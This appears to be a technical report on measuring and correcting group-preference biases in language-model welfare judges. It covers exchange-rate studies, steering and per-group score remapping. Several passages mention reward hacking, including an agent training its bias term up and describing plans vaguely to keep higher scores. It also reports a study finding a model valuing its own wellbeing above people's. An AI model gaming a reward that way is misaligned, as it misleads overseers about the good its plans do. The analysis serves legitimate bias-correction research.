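# Correcting language-model welfare judges without retraining: activation steering and score remapping

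## What is a welfare judge, and what counts as correcting it without retraining?

A welfare judge is a language model that scores or compares outcomes by how good they are for those affected. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, so it acts as a judge when the text ends with a question whose answer is a verdict. A person can read the verdict and make up their own mind. Developers can also use it as a reward, which is a number that a second model, the agent, is trained to increase. A judge may value one group's lives or wellbeing above another's, and anyone who finds such a difference has reason to remove it or set it to a level they choose, preferably without retraining the judge.

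An agent planning a charity's spending might have to choose between saving 100 people in country X from a fatal illness and saving 120 people in country Y. The welfare judge is a language model that reads descriptions of both outcomes and is told to answer "A" or "B" for whichever is better for the people affected. The developers record the probability it gives each answer, then repeat the question with the options swapped and average the results, so that the order of the options does not affect the score. These averages become the rewards for the two plans. If they are 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, the judge has a group preference, meaning that it tends to value one group's welfare above another's, because the plans differ only in country and number of lives, and the plan for Y saves more. The judge's exchange rate is the number of lives in Y that it treats as equal to one life in X, which here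 must be above 1.2. Correcting the judge also requires a target rate, which is the exchange rate it should have. One for one is the obvious candidate, though someone who gives priority to the badly off might defend another.

Evidence for this worry comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which gave a range of models forced choices of this kind and inferred that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) has since tested whether such figures are stable across settings.

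Other judges return a grade instead of a choice. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a filled-in prompt and returns a score from 1 to 10. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) breaks the grade into weighted questions about a chatbot's answer. Whether the answer considers long-term effects has a weight of 1, and whether it agrees with at least three quarters of a list of principles has a weight of 5.

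Researchers want rewards of this type partly because they are dissatisfied with the usual one, which is whether a user liked the reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want at least one widely available mode of each assistant to aim at long-term wellbeing. They point out that the relevant outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe, so developers train on whatever substitute is available. A welfare judge would be one such substitute. The paper also lists "whose interests the objective represents" among the choices that are currently made by default in training.

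### Prompted judges and reward models

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of scorer in an early case close to a welfare judge. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they asked whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list of rules. One model wrote pairs of replies to a question. A second model, with no special training for the job, read the question, the principle and both replies. The researchers used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as labels to train a third model to score any single reply, then trained an assistant to write replies that score higher.

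The second model in that chain is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model whose criterion is in the text it reads, where anyone can edit it. The third is a reward model, which is trained to output a numerical score that another model is then trained to raise. (Kundu and colleagues call it a preference model.) Its criterion is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. A reward model usually reads no instruction, so there may be nothing to reword.

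The numbers also differ in kind. A reward model is trained to score the better reply in each pair higher. On the scale that Kundu and colleagues use, a gap of about 2.3 between two scores means the odds are ten to one that the higher-scoring reply is better. Only the gaps are meaningful, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the odds.

Their judge compared replies in a conversation, so applying their findings to judges that compare outcomes for populations is an inference. But they raised a problem that matters for welfare judges. They wrote that a principle this broad leaves its interpretation to the model, and that the interpretation will depend on culture, language and era and may reflect biases towards certain groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the same problem and adds that such a bias is hard to detect before deployment.

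### Why a small bias matters more in training

In each round of training on a reward, the agent produces several responses to the same task, the judge scores each one, and the procedure adjusts the agent's weights to make the better-scoring responses more likely. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 120 such rounds for each model they trained, with 32 questions a round and eight sampled answers to each question. The judge's score can also be just one part of the reward. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) adds half of a judge's 0-to-4 mark for moral reasoning to an agent's payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That judge had not been validated against human moral judgments.

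Left alone, this process can carry the agent a long way from sensible behaviour in pursuit of score. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the agent's starting behaviour. The agent's training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(agent ‖ starting agent)

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the agent's own responses, p being the probability the agent now gives a response and p₀ the probability it gave that response at the start. The strength of the penalty is β, which Yue and Vance set at 0.2. A large β keeps the agent near where it began, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

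A judge's bias poses a different problem when an agent learns from the scores than when a person reads them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Over thousands of judgments, the noise largely cancels out but the bias remains. The paper calls it reward hacking when training raises the bias term while the true reward stalls or falls. In the charity example, an agent's score would climb because it sends more of the money to country X, while the total good it does stays flat.

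How strongly the judge's bias would affect the agent depends on β. A standard result is that an agent trained to the optimum of the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(reward/β). If the judge's bias adds 0.1 to one plan's reward, it therefore multiplies that plan's odds by exp(0.1/β), which is about 1.6 when β is 0.2 and about 148 when β is 0.02. By contrast, a person who reads a score of 0.7 that should have been 0.6 is misled by only 0.1 and may well discount it.

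Some training methods enlarge small differences further. Yue and Vance, and Wang and colleagues, both use group relative policy optimisation, which compares the responses to one task with each other. Yue and Vance's version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation plus 0.0001. If eight plans are equally good and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for helping country X, those four end up at about +1 and the rest at about −1, almost the same as if the extra had been 0.5. Real plans also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect, and the exponential formula no longer applies as it stands because the method rescales the rewards. Still, a bias too small for a reader to notice can affect training nearly as much as a large one when the options are otherwise almost equal.

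In Yue and Vance's trivia experiments, a judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model it trained then refused 98% of the questions about such capitals whose answers it had known, though none of those questions appeared in its training. A judge's bias in how it values people might become entrenched in a model in the same way, but this is an inference, because quiz answers are right or wrong and trade-offs between lives are not. Adding more judges may not prevent it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a panel reduces the quirks of individual judges but leaves the biases they share, and models that learned from similar text could easily share a view of whose lives count.

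### Four places to correct a judge

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, groups methods for controlling a language model by where they act: on its input, the model itself, its computation, or its output. The same grouping works for judges with one change. The toolkit's output category covers how a model picks its words, but the correction that matters for a judge comes after the score is finished.

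| Where | What changes | Access needed | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the judge reads | Text only | The weights |
| Activations | The numbers the judge computes while reading | Open weights, and software that can alter a running model | The prompt and the weights |
| Scores | The finished number | The scores, and a record of which outcome each belongs to | The whole judge |
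| Weights | The judge itself | A training run, with data and computing power | The prompt and the way the score is read off |

Rewording the instruction takes the least work. A developer can add "count every life equally" and test the effect, even on a judge that a company offers only through a paid interface. Retraining takes the most work. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) first trains a judge to imitate a teacher model's reasoning about bias, then rewards it for picking the right answer in pairs altered to include misleading cues. Retraining may also change how the judge treats everything else, and developers have to repeat it for every new judge.

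In this report, "correcting without retraining" means steering or score remapping. Steering changes a judge's activations during its computation in order to change its output. Score remapping applies a function to the finished scores and leaves the judge itself unchanged. A new prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but it lacks the numerical settings that steering and remapping have, which one can adjust to try to match a target rate. Both methods still require someone to collect judgments from which to find a direction or fit a function. "Without retraining" refers only to the judge, and the agent still goes through training.

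Steering also differs from prompting, though both change a model's activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. Steering may therefore correct a welfare judge in ways that no instruction can, but it may do so by running the judge under conditions that did not arise in its training.

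### Layers, activations and directions

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer mixes some information from the other tokens into each list and outputs lists of the same length. The numbers in these lists are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token, which for a judge are the probabilities of its verdict. Because the model computes new activations for each text while its weights stay the same, steering lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

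A list of a thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes across the list, such as raising the first number a little and lowering the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) illustrates this with the word "king", which can be pictured as a point some way along a "male" direction and some way along a "royal" one. Multiplying the activations by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a single number, the projection, which is used to measure how strongly the concept is present. A steering vector is the direction along which steering moves the model's activations.

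The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, and Braun separates a modest form of it from an ambitious one. Some concepts do seem to fit a straight line well enough to be useful, but he thinks the ambitious claim, that all or nearly all concepts do, is almost certainly false for current language models. Directions can also overlap. If the direction for gender overlaps with the direction for occupation, pushing along one shifts the other. In a welfare judge, "country Y" could overlap with "poor" or "far away", and pushing on the country would then also change how the judge treats poverty or distance.

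Xu and colleagues observe that most research on biased judges changes the input and records how the score moves. They argue for a second account of the same bias, in which it appears as a displacement in the model's activations. A score remap needs only the first account, while steering depends on the second being at least roughly correct for the concept in question.

### Valuing a group and agreeing with it

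Steering a judge "for farmers" could mean making it place more value on farmers' lives and wellbeing, or making it answer as farmers would, about farming or anything else. Mazeika and colleagues address both. Their exchange rates measure how much a model values people from different countries. As a remedy, they propose rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizen assembly, with members drawn from United States census data, which would change whose opinions the model reflects.

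A judge that matches a group's opinions may not value that group equally with others. An assembly of Americans might well put American lives above foreign ones, and a judge that matched its opinions would then be far from a one-for-one rate between countries. A group may also rate its own claims below those of others, as parents often put their children's claims above their own. Steering and remapping towards a target rate change how much the judge values a group. People may consider the group's own views earlier, when they decide what the target rate should be.

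## How is an exchange rate read from a judge, and can it be trusted?

Asking a judge directly for its exchange rate doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's, even though its choices between particular outcomes imply that it does. They therefore infer the rate from thousands of small choices. They first use the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, then derive the rate from those utilities. Each step adds its own assumptions.

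### From choices to utilities

Each question is a forced choice between two outcomes, as in the charity example, except that the prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The researchers ask each question twenty times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and treat the share of answers that favour an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it. With only twenty answers, that share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points for an undecided model, so the method depends on pooling many questions. Anyone who runs a judge on their own computers can avoid this noise by reading its probabilities directly.

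The next step is to fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It gives every outcome a utility, and because the answers vary from one asking to the next, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. If the two means are 0.68 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the square root is 0.71, the gap is 0.96 standard deviations, and the model picks x about 83% of the time. When the means are equal, the probability is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. A fitting program adjusts all the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

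Only the differences between these utilities are meaningful, as with a reward model's scores. Their unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes no prediction. An exchange rate depends only on the quantities at which two outcomes have equal utility, and these stay the same when the utilities are shifted or rescaled.

A set of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would be expensive, so Mazeika and colleagues query 8,965. They choose the first pairs at random, then favour pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few questions so far. On pairs not used in the fit, GPT-4o's utilities predict the preferred outcome 92% of the time, against 50.3% for a program that answers at random. GPT-4o's answers therefore have an underlying order, but an exchange rate depends on the distances between outcomes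 in that order, and those could still be wrong.

### From utilities to a rate

In the exchange-rate experiments every outcome is some number N of units of one good. The good might be lives saved in a particular country, or years of healthy life for a particular person. For each good the researchers fit a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a sets how fast utility grows with N. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 × a, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

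Nothing in the first step forces the utilities onto this curve, so a close fit is informative. If the fit's mean squared error is above 0.05, the researchers publish no rate for that good. This is sensible, but it leaves anyone who wants to correct a judge without rates for the groups the judge treats least regularly. The threshold is also fairly loose. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22 in utility. With a slope of 1, a single outcome that far off the curve is misplaced by about 25% in lives.

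The exchange rate between groups A and B comes from finding quantities that the judge treats as equal, which means setting U_A(N_A) = U_B(N_B):

a_A ln N_A + b_A = a_B ln N_B + b_B

Solving for N_A gives

N_A = exp((b_B − b_A) / a_A) × N_B^(a_B / a_A)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N_B is 1 and the ratio N_A/N_B is the same at every quantity. If the slopes differ, the ratio changes with quantity, so there is no single exchange rate.

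For a hypothetical judge with a_A = 1, b_A = 0, a_B = 0.8 and b_B = 1.6, the formula becomes N_A = 4.95 × N_B^0.8.

| Lives saved in group B | Lives in group A that the judge treats as equal | A lives per B life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 197 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 1,244 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 7,850 | 0.79 |

The judge strongly favours B when the numbers are small. This preference weakens as the numbers grow, and above about 2,981 lives the judge favours A. A developer who tested it only on single lives would conclude that it undervalues A fivefold, and could apply a correction that makes its evaluations worse for plans affecting thousands. The reversal might also be an artefact of extrapolation, if nobody tested the judge on numbers that large.

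Even at small numbers, the exchange rate depends on the direction of the conversion. One B life equals 4.95 A lives, but one A life equals 0.135 B lives, which inverts to 7.4 A lives per B life. Both figures are correct because they describe different points on the same pair of curves. Mazeika and colleagues combine the two directions so that their published rates are reciprocal. A geometric mean, one way to do this, would give 6.05 A lives per B life here. A single combined rate is convenient for a chart, but it leaves out the dependence on quantity that a correction would have to handle.

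### The published rates

The best-known result is a ranking of lives in eleven countries, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives comes from this ranking. In a similar test on religion, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

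Another experiment measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some named people. The researchers call this selfish. However, the option that stands for GPT-4o reads only "You", and it is unclear whether the model takes this to mean an AI. When a critic ran a smaller version of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini, the model valued a life-year for "you" much more than one for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant. This is consistent with the model having learned from human writing that "you" usually means a person. The evidence for selfishness is much weaker than the evidence for the results about countries.

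Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models because the original ones were well behind the frontier. Tests in October 2025 covered categories including race, sex and immigration, and a second set in November covered political affiliation. In the October tests, most models valued white people, men and agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement below others. Only Grok 4 Fast valued groups nearly equally. GPT-5 valued a white life at about a twentieth of a nonwhite one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued it at an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one.

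Grok's result shows that the method doesn't produce lopsided rates for every model. Most of the other models gave similar results, which fits a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that more capable models have more similar utilities. They tentatively attribute this to overlapping training data. But the newer tests follow the original procedure, so they share any flaws it has.

### How much of the rate comes from the question

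The most serious objection is that the prompt is worded as a question about news. The two outcomes are presented as observations about the state of the world, and the model has to choose the preferable implied state. Nothing in the prompt states that the people in the other option will die. A model could reasonably read the question as "which of these would you rather hear?", and how good a piece of news is depends on what one expected beforehand.

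For example, if someone in Nigeria survives malaria, the surprising part is the survival, because the disease is common there. If the survivor is in the United States, the surprising part is that they caught it, which might point to an outbreak. A person who values the two lives equally could still prefer the news from Nigeria. The actual prompts mention terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so the effect should be weaker, though not necessarily zero.

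A critic tested this by rerunning the released code on GPT-4o with the original wording and with a new wording, in which each option stated both who would be saved and who would die. The original wording gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, already some way from the published figure, and the new wording gave 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. For Nigeria and the United States, the extremes of the country chart, it fell from about 12 American lives per Nigerian life to about 2. The new wording kept Nigeria, Japan and the United States in the same order but removed most of the distance between them.

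The team replies that it meant to ask about states of the world, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states, so nobody should expect identical utilities. It also says that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original options hardly changed the size of the rates, and that repeated runs give nearly identical rates. In the published version, Mazeika and colleagues concede that each model can assume its own baseline, but report that this causes little distortion in practice.

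These replies support the claim that the result measures something, but they don't support the interpretation that made it famous, that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person. When the prompt explicitly describes that kind of choice, in which one group lives and the other dies, the exchange rate is much closer to one for one.

Mazeika and colleagues tested robustness by translating the questions into six other languages, altering spelling and punctuation, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options, and placing the questions inside long records of programming work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from each variation correlated strongly with those from the others. But the rephrasings were mild, such as "which would you select?" for "which do you prefer?", and the paper doesn't describe any that state what happens to the people in the other option.

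A high correlation between utilities is also a weak test of an exchange rate. Suppose a judge rates 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in each of two groups, with a slope of 1 for both, and b is 1.8 higher for the second group under one wording and 0.5 higher under another. The two sets of eight utilities have a correlation of 0.97, because most of the variation comes from the number of lives. Yet the exchange rate is exp(1.8), or 6.0, under the first wording and exp(0.5), or 1.6, under the second. That difference is about as large as the change the critic found.

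Letting a model reason before it answers may affect exchange rates as much as wording does. The team has reported informally that the rates move much closer to one when a model writes out its reasoning first. The NeurIPS version of the paper doesn't include this result, so the size of the effect is unknown. Many welfare judges write an explanation before giving a score, so rates measured from instant answers might not apply to them.

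### Counting indifference

Forced choice doesn't let a model answer that two outcomes are equally good. Some models respond to ties by always picking the option in the same position. GPT-4o tends to choose the first option when it is uncertain, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose the second. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model treats as equal utility.

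Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the correct reading. Across many models, averaging over the orders makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting unseen choices, which would be odd if the position habit were hiding some other preference. In their example, GPT-4o picks the first option in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently takes the money when the sum is $10,000 and the car when the sum is $1,000.

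The example supports their interpretation, but it also makes precise exchange rates harder to trust. It shows only that the car is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000 to GPT-4o, and the model is indifferent across at least part of that range. Fitting a smooth curve through a range of indifference produces a single crossing point even if the model has no preference anywhere near it. Published exchange rates may therefore look more precise than the judgments behind them. Researchers could check this directly by allowing a neutral answer. In evaluations of models' cultural preferences, including or omitting a neutral option has changed the results considerably.

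Critics have also questioned the order of the two fitting steps. The first step gives each outcome its own mean and standard deviation without requiring that more of a good thing be better, and it occasionally ranks $600,000 above $800,000. Fitting the curve directly to the choices would use fewer parameters and prevent such errors. However, the existing procedure makes it possible to check whether a logarithmic curve is appropriate, and asking about more pairs removes most of the misorderings. Once someone has checked the curve's shape, the direct fit looks preferable for a correction, which depends on accurate values of a and b for each group.

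A last objection is that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it would do if lives depended on it. This is a weaker objection to a judge than to an agent, because a judge's whole job is to answer such questions, and its answers become the reward. But rates measured with somebody else's questions may not apply to the judge. Mazeika and colleagues ask which state of the world a model prefers, whereas a welfare judge has to say which outcome is better for the people affected. A model with a group preference under the first question plausibly has one under the second, but that is an inference, and the critic's results give little reason to think the preference would be the same size.

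### What an unstable rate does to a correction

Correcting a judge towards a target rate requires measuring its current rate, and any error in that measurement carries over to the corrected rate. Suppose developers want a rate of one for one, measure 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, and apply a correction that divides the rate by 6.2. They then use the judge with a different prompt, under which its uncorrected rate would have been 1.7. If the correction still divides by 6.2, one Japanese life now counts as much as 0.27 American lives. One American life therefore counts as much as 3.6 Japanese lives, which is further from equality than the uncorrected rate of 1.7.

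If the target is one for one, the error left after correction is the true rate divided by the measured one. A correction based on the geometric mean of the two measurements, about 3.2, leaves the judge off by a factor of 1.9 under either wording, in opposite directions. This is much better than no correction where the bias was 6.2, but slightly worse where it was 1.7. Steering may not act like division by a constant, but whoever applies it would still have to choose its strength from the same measurements.

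A similar problem arises even when the measurement is perfect, because the exchange rate can vary with the number of lives. In the invented example, dividing by 4.95 makes one group B life worth one group A life. But the same division makes 100 B lives worth only about 40 A lives, so the judge now undervalues B by a factor of 2.5.

Developers can reduce both problems by measuring the rate under the judge's own prompt, including any reasoning step, and at the quantities the agent's plans will involve. They can also try several wordings that should make no moral difference and treat the spread in the results as the uncertainty in the rate. If the target lies inside that spread, there is no good evidence that the judge needs correcting in either direction. On the critic's figures, GPT-4o prefers Japanese to American lives under both wordings, which is evidence that it needs correcting, but not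 enough to justify a confident correction by a factor of ten.

### Where the target rate comes from

Steering and score remapping both require someone to choose a target exchange rate first. That choice is a moral decision, and the obvious answers conflict.

Equal value per life is the simplest option. It requires the curves for all groups to coincide, with the same a and the same b, so that N lives in one group always equal N lives in any other. The shared curve can have any shape. If it is logarithmic, an agent gets as much reward for raising the number of lives saved from 1 to 10 as for raising it from 10 to 100. Someone who thinks the hundredth life counts as much as the first would want a straight line. A judge could meet either requirement, equality between groups or equality between the first life and the hundredth, without meeting the other.

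Counting life-years gives different targets. If the people saved in group A would live another 50 years on average and those in group B another 40, one B life counts as 0.8 A lives. Supporters can point out that saving a child usually gives more life than saving someone very old. The objection is that groups with shorter life expectancy, often due to poverty, would count for less because of a disadvantage they already suffer. Quality-adjusted life-years raise the same problem for people with chronic illness or disability, because each of their remaining years counts for less.

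The choice also affects whether a measured rate counts as a bias. The prompts about countries give no ages, so a model may assume them. Nigeria's population is much younger than Japan's, so a judge that counted life-years would have some reason to rank a typical Nigerian life higher. Counting life-years cannot explain why Japanese lives rank above American ones, since Japan's population is older. Stating ages in the prompt would separate the effect of assumed ages from bias about nationality.

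A third possibility is to let people decide. Mazeika and colleagues simulate a citizen assembly to get target preferences for a fine-tuning experiment. In a real assembly, randomly selected members deliberate on a contested question. In the much simpler simulation, a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays six people for each question and votes as each of them. Their age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state come from profiles in the 2023 American Community Survey, and the researchers randomly assign each one a party, Democrat or Republican. With six votes, the target probabilities can change only in steps of about 17 percentage points.

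The instructions to the simulated citizens also involve moral and political choices. They treat the two parties differently, telling the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. The model playing the citizens may also have group preferences, which could pass into the target that is supposed to remove them. The researchers describe the assembly as a proof of concept, acknowledge its demographic and cultural limits, and leave open who should have the authority to shape an AI's values.

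A real assembly would avoid the circularity, but turning its votes into a target rate would require asking its members the same kind of question, and their answers would be just as sensitive to wording. Those answers might also give different slopes for different groups, and the target rate would then change with the number of lives at stake.

Some people would refuse to name a rate. They may believe that nobody should trade one person's life against another's, or that certain trades are forbidden however many lives they save. Mazeika and colleagues note that utilities can express such rules only awkwardly, with infinite values. An exchange rate cannot express them, so a developer who accepts such a rule would have to enforce it outside the score, for instance by removing forbidden plans before the judge sees them.

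## How can scores be remapped to meet a target exchange rate?

Once developers have a measured exchange rate and a target rate, they can try to close the gap by changing the judge's scores after it produces them. Choosing the function that changes the scores is the hard part. The adjustments engineers usually apply treat every score alike, and none of them can change an exchange rate.

### Why one function for all scores fails

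An exchange rate comes from pairs of outcomes that the judge scores equally. Suppose N_A lives in group A and N_B lives in group B both score 3. Any function f turns both scores into f(3), so the two outcomes stay level. If f is also increasing, meaning that a higher score always comes out higher, it can't bring two different scores together, so it creates no new matches either. In symbols,

f(U_A(N_A)) = f(U_B(N_B)) exactly when U_A(N_A) = U_B(N_B)

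Applying an increasing function f to the judge's scores changes the numbers but not the preferences they represent. Each quantity in A therefore still matches the same quantity in B, so no increasing f can change an exchange rate between outcomes that are certain. Mazeika and colleagues state the general principle that a set of preferences determines a utility function only up to monotonic transformations.

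This rules out the standard tools for adjusting a model's confidence. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant. Platt scaling multiplies every score by one constant, adds another and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. Both are increasing functions if the multiplier is positive.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and because the steps are flat, it can turn a preference into a tie. In the running example from the previous section, the judge scores N lives in group A as ln N and N lives in group B as 0.8 ln N + 1.6, so one A life scores 0 and one B life scores 1.6. A step covering every score from 0 to 2 would make those two lives equal, but it would also make one A life equal to seven A lives, which score 1.95.

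A judge that compares two outcomes has the same limitation. If it gives each outcome a 50% chance of being better, a function that treats the two alike must leave both at 50%.

### What a single function does change

The shape of f matters when someone averages scores over uncertain results, even if f leaves the ranking of certain outcomes unchanged. Take a plan with an even chance of saving 1 life or 100. If the judge scores ln N, where N is the number of lives saved, the plan's average score is (0 + 4.61)/2, or 2.30, which is also the score for saving 10 lives for certain. An agent trained to raise its average reward would therefore choose 11 certain lives over this gamble. Applying the exponential function turns ln N into N, so the average becomes 50.5 and the agent would choose the gamble over 50 certain lives.

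The change also affects trade-offs between groups when the outcome for one group is uncertain. In the running example, an even chance of saving 1 or 100 B lives is worth as much as saving 31 A lives for certain before the exponential function is applied, and 101 after. Someone who tested the judge with gambles might conclude that the remap had changed how the judge values the two groups, when it had changed only the judge's attitude to risk.

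All this assumes that the judge scores each result separately and that training averages the scores. If the judge instead reads a description of the whole gamble and gives it one score, the gamble is another outcome, and the proof above applies to it too. Before remapping, the two procedures agree for some judges. Mazeika and colleagues call this the expected utility property, meaning that the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its possible results. A nonlinear remap breaks that agreement, so developers need to know which procedure their training uses.

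Even a remap that only rescales the scores can change how an agent trained on them behaves. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that halving every reward leaves a judge's ranking accuracy unchanged, but an agent trained with a KL penalty behaves as if the penalty's weight, β, had doubled. They prove that no benchmark based only on the order of scores can detect this. Developers sometimes bend or cap rewards to limit overoptimisation, which is a different aim from correcting an exchange rate.

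### One function per group

A single function gives equal scores the same new value, so the remap that works uses a separate function for each group. Equal scores from different groups can then receive different values.

Suppose the judge's scores for a group follow the curve U = a ln N + b, and the developers want them to follow a* ln N + b* instead. They first recover ln N from the score, which gives (U − b)/a, and then put it into the target curve:

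U′ = (a*/a)(U − b) + b*

The measured slope a and offset b belong to the group. The target slope a* is the same for all groups, since otherwise the exchange rate would still vary with the number of lives. The target offsets b* carry the exchange rate. Setting the two remapped curves equal gives

a* ln N_A + b*_A = a* ln N_B + b*_B

and so ln(N_A/N_B) = (b*_B − b*_A)/a*. If R* is the target number of A lives per B life, the offsets must satisfy

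b*_B − b*_A = a* ln R*

If the target is parity, R* is 1 and ln R* is 0, so A and B have the same offset. If the developers count life-years and want one B life to equal 0.8 A lives, B's offset must be 0.22 below A's when a* is 1.

In the running example, the full remap, with a* = 1 and both target offsets at 0, leaves A's scores unchanged and turns each B score U into 1.25 × (U − 1.6). A shortcut is to just subtract 1.6 from every B score, because one B life scores 1.6 more than one A life. The table shows how many A lives the judge treats as equal to each B life under each correction.

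| Lives saved in group B | No correction | Offset only | Offset and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 1 |

Subtracting 1.6 has the same effect as dividing the rate by 4.95 in the previous section, and it gives parity only at one life. At 10,000 lives, it increases the judge's error from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 6.3. Correcting the slope as well removes the error at every quantity.

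The full remap depends on a measured slope, so it is more fragile than it appears in the table. If B's true slope is 0.8 but the developers measure 0.75, the remapped judge treats 100 B lives as equal to 136 A lives, and 10,000 B lives as equal to about 18,500. When all the agent's plans involve similar numbers of lives, it may be safer to correct only the offset, choosing it to give parity in the middle of the range. Subtracting 0.68 instead of 1.6 gives parity at 100 lives and keeps the exchange rate within a factor of 1.6 of parity from 10 to 1,000 lives.

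The choice of a* affects training but not the exchange rate. Training an agent to the optimum with a KL penalty multiplies a plan's odds by 2^(a*/β) if the plan saves twice as many lives. When β is 0.2, that factor is 32 if a* is 1 and 16 if a* is 0.8. Developers who want to change only the exchange rate can keep a* close to the judge's original slopes or adjust β to compensate.

They can also choose a different curve. Since (U − b)/a recovers ln N, its exponential is the number of lives the score represents. Multiplying that number by the group's target rate gives an equivalent number of A lives, and any increasing function of the result can serve as the reward. This lets them choose the exchange rate and the attitude to risk separately.

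### What is left for the judge to do

There is an obvious objection. If someone knows the group and the number of lives, and the score depends on nothing else, they can compute the remapped score without asking the judge at all. The judge is useful only for what the curve leaves out, such as how much pain an illness causes or how well people recover. Its score is better written as

U = a ln N + b + e

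where e is its response to everything else in the description. The remap turns e into (a*/a) × e. In the running example, that makes every such detail count 25% more for group B than it did before.

Whether this is right depends on why B's slope was low. If the judge squeezes all differences between B outcomes, so that severe pain also moves its score less for B than for A, stretching the scale restores them. If it is insensitive only to the number of B lives, the stretch overstates everything else. A detail that used to add 0.4 in both groups would now add 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B. Developers can find out by varying the severity of an illness while holding the number of people fixed. If the judge reacts equally in both groups, they should use a different correction:

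U′ = U + (a* − a) ln N + b* − b

This version gives the same exchange rate and leaves e unchanged, but it needs the number of people for every outcome the judge scores. The first version needs those numbers only when the developers fit the curves, at least for outcomes that affect a single group.

### Labels, mixtures and overlapping groups

Both versions require a label for the group an outcome affects. Test-set prompts state the group, but an agent's plan may mention only "a clinic in Lagos", which someone, probably another language model, has to turn into a label. If the labeller marks an outcome of 100 B lives as an A outcome, the remap leaves its score at 5.28 and the judge still counts it as 197 A lives. If it marks 100 A lives as a B outcome, the score falls from 4.61 to 3.76, equivalent to only 43 A lives. The distortion is greatest for small numbers, where one A life with the wrong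 label counts as about a seventh of a life. An agent that writes its own plans would also have a reason to describe B outcomes vaguely enough to pass for A outcomes and so keep their higher scores.

Many plans affect more than one group, but the judge gives each plan a single score. Suppose a plan saves 10 lives in A and 10 in B. The uncorrected judge treats 10 B lives alone as equal to 31 A lives, so if it adds the two parts, it values the plan at 41 A lives and gives it a score of 3.72. Remapping that score as an A outcome leaves the value at 41 lives, and remapping it as a B outcome gives 14. Neither group's function gives 20, the correct value under parity.

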